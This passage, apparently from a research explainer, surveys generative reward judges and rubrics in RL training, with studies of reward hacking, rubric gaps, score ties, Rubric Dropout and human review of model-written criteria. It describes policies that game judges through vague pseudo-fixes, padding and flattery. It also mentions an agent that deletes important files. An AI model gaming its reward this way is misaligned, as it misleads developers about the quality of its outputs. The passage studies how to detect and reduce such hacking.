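The two 4B judges agreed with the reference judge almost equally often, but the reference judge gave high scores only to policies trained against the judge that had imitated its reasoning. A likely explanation is that the imitating judge also picked up the reference judge's weaknesses, so a policy that learns to exploit them can fool both judges.

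Rubrics helped a judge much more on the static test than in training. Liu and colleagues had the reference judge write a rubric for each prompt. With these rubrics, agreement rose from 41.73 to 60.90 for a prompted Qwen3-14B that was not trained as a judge. For the fine-tuned version, agreement rose only from 87.82 to 89.72, and policies still hacked that judge.

These results don't show that reasoning judges are safer than ordinary reward models, because the study didn't include ordinary reward models. Unlike those models, its non-reasoning judges read written instructions, learned from scores instead of comparisons, and kept the layer that generates text. They resemble a generative reward model that gives no critique.

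Other work further complicates the case for judges that reason. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares judges of 0.6 to 14 billion weights that reason with ones that only answer. The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed test answers at every size, but the answer-only judges often did better when used to train policies. Making the answer-only judge larger kept helping even when it was bigger than the policy. The training method differed from that of Liu and colleagues, which may explain some of the conflict. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) finds that, within one family of models, weaker judges are hacked faster. A more capable judge is therefore a reasonable precaution, but whether reasoning helps depends on how the judge learned to reason and how the policy is trained.

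### Misapplied criteria and missing criteria

Rubrics make it possible to ask which criterion went wrong. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a reward in which a judge decides whether each criterion describes the answer (g = 1) or not (g = 0). Each criterion has a weight w, positive for a merit and negative for a fault:

reward = ( Σ w·g for merits + Σ |w|·(1 − g) for faults ) / Σ |w|

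Suppose the rubric for the short story gives 5 points for pointing out that the ending contradicts the opening, 3 for suggesting a fix, and −2 for unearned praise. The critical answer does the first two and earns 2 points for avoiding the third, so it scores (5 + 3 + 2)/10 = 1. The flattering answer points out the contradiction but suggests no fix and gives unearned praise, so it scores 5/10 = 0.5.

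A policy could add a vague remark that the judge mistakes for a fix, which would raise the flattering answer's score without improving the answer. In that case, the judge has misapplied a criterion. But if the rubric doesn't mention praise, a flattering answer with a real fix would score 8/8 without any mistake by the judge.

To measure misapplied criteria, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. A panel of three models not used in training, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, checked the results with the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the share, by weight, of the criteria newly credited by the training judge that all three panel models rejected.

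| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Newly credited criteria that the panel rejected, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Newly credited criteria that the panel rejected, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

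By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, the judge was wrong about most of the criteria it newly marked as met. The true share of errors may be higher, since one panel member's approval was enough to count a criterion as met. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 sort 53,447 of these errors. In 36%, the judge gave full credit to an answer that met only part of a compound criterion. In 35%, it credited something the answer never stated, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a matching topic in place of the exact point. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Splitting compound criteria into separate ones might prevent the first kind of error, but the study doesn't test this.

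The researchers also propose a warning sign that requires no outside judge. At each checkpoint, the policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers compare the probability it gives those answers with and without the rubric. If the policy has learned the rubric's requirements during training, the two probabilities should grow closer. In every run, they were closest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The weak judge's scores kept rising until about the end, so they couldn't be used to decide when to stop.

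The missing criteria caused a different problem. In the medical run with the strong judge, a panel of three models compared answers from the trained model and the original. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. In ratings made without the rubric on a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

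The weighting of the rubrics may explain this. About 90% of the weight went to criteria that rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9% went to criteria that rewarded avoiding faults or required the judge to check whether a statement was true. A clinician can list what a good answer should mention, but not every way it could be misleading or bloated. During training, the share of "contains something" criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the other criteria fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

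Even an outside benchmark can fail to show this decline if its rubrics have the same gap. The model trained with the strong judge kept improving on HealthBench until the end of the run, although judges without a rubric preferred the original model. About 76% of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics also goes to criteria that reward a response for including something.

The evidence about the rubrics' balance is correlational, and Mahmoud and colleagues didn't retrain a model with more criteria about faults. They checked the panel against medical and scientific experts on individual criteria, but the overall preferences came from AI models, which might dislike long answers more than patients or doctors would. They also trained only one policy per setting. Still, the reversal doesn't depend on a weak judge misreading the rubric, since the same three models gave both sets of verdicts.

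Training with the strong judge reduced the loss of quality but did not eliminate it. Judges comparing the models without a rubric found that overall quality fell by 0.95 points in medicine and 0.31 in science with the strong judge, compared with 2.26 and 1.65 with the weak one. A developer who sees reward hacking should therefore find out whether the judge or the rubric is causing it before switching to a better judge. If a strong judge using the same rubric disagrees that the newly credited criteria are met, the problem is the training judge. If it agrees but people dislike the answers, the rubric needs another criterion.

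### When scores tie

A model can also fail to learn a criterion because the judge gives different answers the same score. GRPO uses only the score differences within a group of answers to one prompt, so if all the scores are equal, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that group. Ordinary reward models rarely have this problem because their scores can take almost any value, while a judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts on a few criteria can produce only a few different totals.

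*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures ties in two ways, as the share of pairs with equal scores and as the share of groups in which every score is equal. If six of eight answers score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0, then 15 of the 28 possible pairs are tied, or 53.6%. The model can still learn from this group, since the advantages are about +0.47 for each of the six, −0.28 for the answer scoring 0.6 and −2.56 for the answer scoring 0. But the six tied answers are reinforced equally, even if one is much better than the other five.

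Near-ties can also magnify small errors. If seven answers score 0.80 and one scores 0.81, dividing its difference from the mean by the tiny standard deviation gives it an advantage of about 2.65. It would get the same advantage if it scored 1.00. A judge's slight bias toward a phrase can therefore have as much influence as a large difference in quality, provided the other answers tie.

Zhang and colleagues compared yes-or-no verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 on each criterion. They trained two small policies with two judges on medical and scientific questions, and a stronger model graded the results. Ratings led to fewer tied pairs in all eight settings and a better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with the more capable judge, gpt-oss-20b. Yet that judge's ratings agreed slightly less with a panel of stronger models than its yes-or-no verdicts did, so the finer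 scale seems to have helped by separating answers, not by improving individual judgments. Many of the gains were small, and the final grades came from the same kind of rubric, so they wouldn't reveal a missing criterion.

Checking all the criteria in one call is cheaper than making a separate call for each, but it can increase ties. With the smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B, it raised the share of tied pairs in science from 32.5% to 57.0% for one policy and from 26.3% to 63.6% for the other. For the second policy, a third of all groups then gave no training signal. The effect was much smaller with gpt-oss-20b.

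### Hiding part of the rubric

If a policy hacks a rubric because the rubric never changes, changing it might help. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, remove a random set of criteria from the reward at each training step. With m_k equal to 1 for a criterion that stays and 0 for one that goes, s_k for whether the answer meets it and w_k for its weight, the reward becomes

reward = Σ m_k·w_k·s_k / Σ m_k·w_k

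The judge scores all answers to the same prompt on the same criteria, since GRPO would otherwise compare scores from different rubrics. The selection of criteria varies between steps, so a trick that satisfies only "well organised" doesn't raise the score on steps that leave that criterion out. An answer that is better in many ways scores well under almost any selection. The method requires no extra calls to the judge.

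They trained Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion weights, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference judge, which costs about 20 times as much. The results for the largest model were:

| | Highest reference score | Average reference score, steps 400–600 | Criteria that only the training judge credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.4% |
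| Medicine, about half the criteria removed | 31.5% | 30.1% | 37.2% |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| Science, about half the criteria removed | 69.8% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

Rubric Dropout slowed the late decline without stopping it. In science, the reference score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria removed. The peak scores barely differed, so a developer who can regularly check scores with a reference judge could get most of the benefit by stopping training at the peak. In medicine, the full-rubric model's peak score was higher than the late average with dropout. The method is most useful to developers who can't tell when to stop. Removing about 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results in medicine than removing none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered.

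Repeated criteria weaken the method. If three criteria require the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear together only 12.5% of the time. The rest of the time, the policy can still earn a reward with the same trick. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and removes them together, so the shared requirement disappears 50% of the time. It raised the reference judge's scores further at every model size and in both subjects. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers did worse in medicine than leaving the rubric unchanged. Yang and colleagues suspect that this put the most pressure on the criteria that the policy was learning to exploit.

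Each condition had only one run, and the reference judge also worked from rubrics. Randomly removing criteria may make a misapplied criterion harder to exploit, but it can't add a missing one. If the rubric for the short story doesn't mention unearned praise, an answer loses no points for flattery, whichever criteria remain.

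## Why have developers moved to generative judges, and who writes the criteria now?

Developers have moved towards generative judges because these judges can apply different criteria to each question and can improve a verdict by using more computing time. Developers also hope to need fewer human labels. Published results don't show that generative judges are better at everything, and some developers still combine them with ordinary reward models. Language models now write many of the criteria, but without expert help they miss requirements that experts consider essential.

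The shift followed the success of reinforcement learning in maths and code, where a program can check whether an answer is right. Most other tasks have no such check. Ordinary reward models can score those tasks, but *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) objects that these models need many comparisons and tend to learn surface traits such as length. In 2024, Mahan and colleagues trained generative reward models that could reason before giving a verdict. In 2025, researchers began training judges to write their own criteria as well.

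### How DeepSeek-GRM reaches a score

An ordinary reward model gives the same answer the same score every time, so running it again adds nothing. A judge that writes its verdict can reason differently on each attempt, and a program can combine the attempts. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, a study from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and Tsinghua University, used this to build DeepSeek-GRM from Google's Gemma-2-27B. It scores answers in six steps:

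1. The model reads the question and the answers, then writes principles for judging them.
2. It critiques the answers using those principles.
3. It gives each answer a score from 1 to 10.
4. It repeats the first three steps up to 32 times, with the answers in a new order each time.
5. A second model, the meta reward model, rates each attempt, and a program discards the lower-rated half.
6. The program adds up the remaining scores for each answer.

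Suppose a judge makes four attempts at scoring two replies to the short story, giving the critical reply 7, 8, 5 and 6 and the flattering reply 6, 5, 8 and 6. The critical reply wins on total score, 26 to 25. If the meta reward model filters out the last two attempts, the critical reply wins 15 to 11. Adding scores also produces a finer scale, with 289 possible totals for 32 attempts instead of ten for one.

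The model learned to do this in two stages. Liu and colleagues first had language models judge answers whose ranking was already known. They discarded wrong judgments, along with questions that a model always got right, and trained DeepSeek-GRM on the rest. For some questions they told the model which answer was best, but it then sometimes took shortcuts in its critique. The second stage was reinforcement learning with a simple reward:

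reward = +1 if the best answer gets the highest score, −1 otherwise

This reward depends only on the scores, so the model can write any principles that lead to the right choice. It also reads the answers before it writes the principles, so it could pick principles that suit an answer it already favours.

The principles help. Without them, DeepSeek-GRM's average score on four tests fell from 69.9 to 67.5. An earlier trial suggested that their quality matters too. On difficult chat questions, an untrained Gemma judge scored 59.1% without principles and 64.0% with principles it wrote itself. It scored 68.0% when the researchers kept only principles that had led to correct verdicts. A judge in real use couldn't apply that filter, because it would need to know the correct verdict.

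The main results compare DeepSeek-GRM with an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model that the team built from the same base model and trained on compatible data:

| Scorer | RewardBench | Human preferences | Checkable answers | RMB, a broader test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one attempt | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
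| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 attempts | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.0 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 attempts with the filter | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

DeepSeek-GRM has the better average, but the ordinary reward model did best on human preferences and on answers that a program can check. DeepSeek-GRM's advantage comes from the other two tests, especially RMB.

The meta reward model is an ordinary reward model trained to predict whether an attempt reached the right verdict. Going from one attempt to 32 raised the average by 1.1 points, and using the meta reward model to filter the attempts raised it by another 1.8. Keeping only the attempt it rated highest gave 71.5, better than a vote among all 32. Much of the benefit of repeated judging therefore came from an ordinary reward model, the kind that generative judges were supposed to replace.

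Repeated judging can also substitute for a larger model. On RewardBench, the 27-billion-weight model with 32 attempts did about as well as a version with 671 billion weights. But these results cover only fixed tests, because Liu and colleagues left training a policy with the judge to future work.

### Longer reasoning and written rubrics

A month later, *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) took a simpler approach. Its judge, RRM, reads two answers, reasons at length and names a winner. It was trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded only the right choice, with no sample reasoning to imitate. To isolate the effect of reasoning, the researchers trained a second judge on the same data to name the winner immediately. With 32 billion weights, the reasoning judge scored 98.3% on RewardBench's reasoning questions, against 90.9% for the second judge. It did worse on the hardest chat questions,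 at 81.1% against 85.1%, and the two judges' overall scores were less than a point apart.

An ordinary Skywork reward model beat both on RewardBench, with 94.3% overall. But when the task was to pick a correct answer from 32 candidates, mostly in maths and science, RRM succeeded 77.4% of the time and the Skywork model 55.8%. Some of that lead probably comes from RRM's base model, which already had training in long reasoning. Reasoning seems to help most when the judge has to work out whether an answer is correct.

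Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, used written rubrics as the reward for training a policy. For each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific questions, a language model read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria, labelling each one "essential", "important", "optional" or "pitfall". A judge, GPT-4o-mini, then scored the policy's answers. In one method, the judge checked each criterion separately and a program added up the results, using weights the researchers had set for the labels. In the other, the judge read the whole rubric, decided how to weigh the criteria, and gave one rating from 1 to 10. The single rating worked better overall, but the weighted sum is easier to inspect.

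In a follow-up experiment on HealthBench, a policy trained with rubrics scored 35.9%, compared with 23.9% for one trained on ratings from 1 to 10. In the main experiments, using a fixed list of general criteria for every question did worse than using a separate rubric for each. But the HealthBench gains may be overstated, because GPT-4o-mini graded the policies both during and after training, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that policies learn to exploit its mistakes.

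### What developers say they use

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report on its more recent models, states that the company no longer trains ordinary reward models for tasks that a program can't check. Instead, it prepares training data with rubrics and uses a generative reward model to score the answers. The policy itself is the judge, so one set of weights learns both to answer and to evaluate. DeepSeek credits this design with robust scoring and says it needs "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". The report's one-paragraph description gives no figures for these claims and doesn't explain who writes the rubrics.

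Models tend to favour their own writing, but this bias is less of a problem when a policy judges itself in GRPO, the method DeepSeek uses. The answers compared in each group all come from the same policy, so a general preference for its own style raises every score and cancels out. Shared mistakes don't cancel out, because a policy that treats a false claim as true when writing an answer will probably do the same when scoring it. The judge's interpretation of a criterion may also shift during training, even if nobody edits the rubric.

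The criteria reach DeepSeek's final model indirectly. The company first trains more than ten specialist models in fields such as maths, coding and following instructions, using reinforcement learning with criteria suited to each field. The final model then writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities that the specialists would have given each token. To trace a behaviour of the final model, an auditor would have to find the specialist it came from, and then the rubric used to train that specialist.

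Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, still combines several methods. *GLM-5* (2026), its report on the model of that name, lists the strengths and weaknesses of each:

| Scorer | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in a program | Precise and easy to interpret | Covers only what a fixed rule can express |
| Outcome reward model, which rates the finished answer | Consistent scores, efficient training | Easier for the policy to hack |
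| Generative reward model | Harder to hack | Scores vary more between attempts |

The company also trains on answers written by people, to bring the model's style closer to human writing. These answers can convey a standard of good prose that nobody has written down as criteria.

Meta was still using trained reward models for its social chatbots in April 2025. Few developers publish this much detail, so these cases show the direction of change but not how far the industry has moved. *GLM-5* also explains why a company might keep an ordinary reward model: its scores are consistent, which is valuable in training, and take little computation to produce.

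### What each approach costs

A generative judge needs much more computation, because it writes its critique one token at a time. Suppose a policy writes eight answers to one prompt:

| Scorer | Work needed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 8 scores |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 attempts with the filter | 32 written judgments of all eight answers, plus 32 filter scores |
| RRM, comparing every pair once | 28 written comparisons |
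| RRM, comparing every pair five times | 140 written comparisons |
| Judge checking ten criteria separately | 80 verdicts |

A knockout tournament would reduce RRM's 28 comparisons to seven, but it would identify only the best answer instead of ranking all eight. During training, Gunjal and colleagues had their policy write 16 answers per question. For 20,000 questions, one pass through the data would take 320,000 scores from an ordinary reward model, but between 2.2 and 6.4 million verdicts if every criterion were checked separately.

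Nvidia's scorer for written principles is a cheaper compromise, because it doesn't write a critique.

Savings on labels can offset some of the computing cost, but generative reward models still need labels. RRM was trained on about 420,000 comparisons, more than Anthropic used for Constitutional AI. GPT-4o or an answer-checking program supplied about 260,000 of the labels. Human labels for those comparisons would have cost about $260,000 at Lambert's lower price of a dollar each.

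Rubrics require fewer judgments than preference data, but each judgment takes more skill. A crowdworker can choose the better of two chat replies, while a medical rubric needs a clinician. In *Rubricon*, a study from the company Handshake AI, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) note that a dataset of expert rubrics can require hundreds of physicians or bankers. The expense of hiring these experts is the main reason developers ask models to write rubrics.

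### Where the criteria come from

People still influence most rubrics, but often without writing any criteria:

| Author of the criteria | What people contribute | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | The criteria themselves | HealthBench |
| A model working from an expert's answer | The answer | *Rubrics as Rewards*, in part |
| A model working from preference data | Choices between answers | *OpenRubrics* |
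| A model working from the question and the answers to be judged | Labels for training the judge, but no criteria | DeepSeek-GRM |

*OpenRubrics* (2025) infers a separate rubric for each question, whereas Inverse Constitutional AI looks for one list of criteria that explains a whole dataset. A language model compares the preferred answer with the rejected one and writes criteria that would explain the choice. The researchers keep a rubric only if judging the answers with it reproduces the recorded preference, then use these rubrics to train a model that writes new ones.

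Suppose the labelers had preferred the flattering reply to the short story. The model might then write the criterion "responds warmly to the user's work", and the filter would keep it because it predicts the labelers' choice. The rubric would preserve the labelers' mistake, but a developer could at least read it and object.

Tkachenko and colleagues use neither human preferences nor human-written criteria as the standard. Their method, Rubricon, collects answers from a strong model and a weak one and calculates, for each criterion,

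edge = strong model's pass rate − weak model's pass rate

Rubricon discards any criterion whose edge is below −0.10. This removes many bad criteria, but it also assumes that the strong model is better in every respect. If the strong model avoided unearned praise in 60% of its answers and the weak one in 80%, the edge would be −0.20, and Rubricon would discard the criterion against unearned praise.

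### Testing model-written rubrics against human ones

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report the largest gap in *RubricBench*. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers that are hard to judge. In many pairs, the worse answer is longer, better formatted or more confident. Experts wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each question without seeing the answers, so they couldn't tailor the criteria to a favourite. Two people worked separately, and a senior reviewer kept the criteria on which both agreed.

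Ordinary and generative reward models picked the better answer about half the time, no better than guessing. Judges that first wrote their own rubric reached about 58%. Giving judges the human rubric instead raised accuracy by 27 points. The models handled explicit instructions well but missed unstated needs, such as rest breaks in a walking tour for elderly visitors or avoiding jargon when explaining blockchain to grandparents. More computing time brought diminishing returns with model-written rubrics, while human rubrics kept helping.

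The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary questions. Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose misleading pairs, and picked some because AI judges had reasoned badly about them.

The medical results in *Rubrics as Rewards* seem to conflict with this. Policies trained on physicians' rubrics scored 34.8% on HealthBench, slightly below the 35.9% for model-written rubrics. But the model had reference answers when it wrote those rubrics. When it wrote rubrics without reference answers, the score fell to 32.0%. The reference answers seem to have supplied much of the knowledge that physicians would otherwise put into the criteria.

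*RubricRAG* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with medical and research questions. Rubrics written by models reflected the general purpose of a question but left out the detailed clinical requirements in human rubrics. They were closest to the human rubrics when the models were given human rubrics for similar questions or had trained on them. Letting the models reason first made their rubrics less like the human ones.

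A model may also generate the right criteria but fail to select them. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, studied the checks lawyers and advisers make before a company signs a deal. They had GPT-5.6-sol search the documents in five ways, such as clause by clause or by following a company's name from one document to another. On four test tasks, this produced 336 to 478 possible criteria per task and covered 87.6% of the criteria senior professionals had written.

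| Criteria kept per task | Share of expert criteria covered, automatic ranking | Share covered, best choices made with the expert list in view |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24.3% | 81.6% |
| 60 | 34.9% | 87.6% |
| 200 | 72.2% | 87.6% |

The ranking method is partly responsible because it favours criteria that resemble many others in the pool. The top of the list fills with restatements of the same point, while a rare but important check ranks low. When the same model was asked once for a rubric, that rubric covered about 78% of the expert criteria, averaged over three types of task. This suggests that models can do better than this ranking, unless the rubric was very long. Having a language model remove weak criteria also failed, because it removed useful ones. The exact percentages are uncertain, since the study has only four test tasks and no human checked GPT-5.6-sol's decisions about which criteria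 matched.

Model-written criteria can also be too lenient. In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) trained AI agents to use tools such as web search and file management safely, using a rubric that GPT-5.1 wrote for each training task. For 200 of the tasks, they scored the same behaviour with human-revised rubrics and with rubrics by GPT-5.1 and two other models. The patterns were broadly similar, but the human-revised rubrics were generally stricter, apparently because people had tightened vague or permissive criteria.

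GPT-5.1's scores differed from the human-revised ones by 0.115 on average, about as much as its own repeated attempts differed from one another (0.120). Some of this agreement would be automatic if people had started from GPT-5.1's drafts. The average difference can also be small even when one of the differences is serious. For example, an agent that deletes important files because a user asked it to "clear unnecessary files" has failed badly, even if it satisfies every other criterion.

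Human rubrics have faults too. Tkachenko and colleagues excluded the chemistry questions in one dataset because some expert criteria were vague and others demanded inconsistent numerical precision. They also found that HealthBench's human-written answers don't score highly on its own human-written rubrics. Low agreement with an expert rubric can therefore come from flaws in that rubric rather than in the model. Still, agreement was modest when Rubricon's rubrics and expert rubrics ranked the same eight answers. The average correlation was 0.428, where 1 would be a perfect match, and the next-best method reached 0.393.

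### Bringing people's reasons back

Developers can also ask people for the reasons that ordinary comparisons leave out. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) note that a generative reward model choosing between two answers can be right half the time by guessing. If training rewards only the verdict, it also reinforces poor critiques that happen to end in the right choice.

They used 60,000 comparisons, of which 12,000 came with human critiques. From these critiques, another language model extracted the key points that a good judgment should mention. A helper model learned to write such points for comparisons without a critique and to mark each one as correctly covered, missing or wrong in the judge's text. With m points covered, u missing and e wrong, the critique's score is

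2m / (2m + u + 2e)

Suppose the short story example has four key points: the ending contradicts the opening, the critical reply suggests a fix, the other reply's praise is undeserved, and that other reply barely mentions the problem. A critique that covers two of these, omits one and gets one wrong scores 4/7, or 0.57. The judge receives credit for its critique only if its verdict is also right.

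Rewarding good critiques as well as correct verdicts raised average accuracy on seven tests, compared with training on verdicts alone, from 67.4% to 70.3% for a judge built on Gemma and from 65.9% to 69.2% for a smaller Qwen judge. Without the critique reward, the share of the Gemma judge's correct verdicts that came with unreliable critiques rose from 17.1% to 25.8%.

The new judge also worked better for training a small chatbot, whose instruction-following score rose from 84.8% to 87.1%. With the verdict-only judge, the score fell to 83.7%. Performance improved as Li and colleagues added more human critiques, and even a few thousand helped. The human reasons still passed through a language model before they reached the judge, and another model assessed the critiques. Even so, the method keeps information that would have been lost in 12,000 ordinary choices.

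### Can people review criteria they did not write?

The strongest argument for model-written rubrics is that people can correct them. An expert who would need an hour to write a rubric may need only minutes to fix a draft. The draft also lets the expert see choices that a judge would otherwise make without stating them, such as labelling completeness "essential" and brevity "optional". Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review generated rubrics and expect this approach to save a lot of time, though they did not measure the time saved or how many faults reviewers catch.

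There is too much text for people to realistically review in full. The two datasets in *Rubrics as Rewards* contain roughly 280,000 to 800,000 criteria. At 30 seconds each, one person would need between 2,300 and 6,700 hours to read them. DeepSeek-GRM would be even harder to review, because it writes new principles on every attempt. With 20,000 prompts and 32 attempts each, it would produce 640,000 lists of principles, and a reviewer could read them only after the model had used them.

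Reviewers can also overlook missing criteria. Someone who reads 60 plausible criteria for a company purchase can delete the bad ones, but may not notice that two-thirds of the experts' requirements are absent. A better judge can't make up for those missing criteria during training.

Reviewing a sample of rubrics is more useful if it changes how the model writes the rest. In *RUBAS*, people revised rubrics for 200 of 2,353 training tasks. Correcting only those would leave more than 90% untouched, but the reviewers also found that model-written criteria tended to be too permissive, and developers could use that finding to revise the model's instructions. To find omissions, reviewers could write their own criteria before seeing any answers, as the experts in *RubricBench* did, and then compare them with the model's list. This takes longer than approving a draft, so a developer would have to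 reserve it for a sample and for the tasks where a missing criterion could do the most harm.
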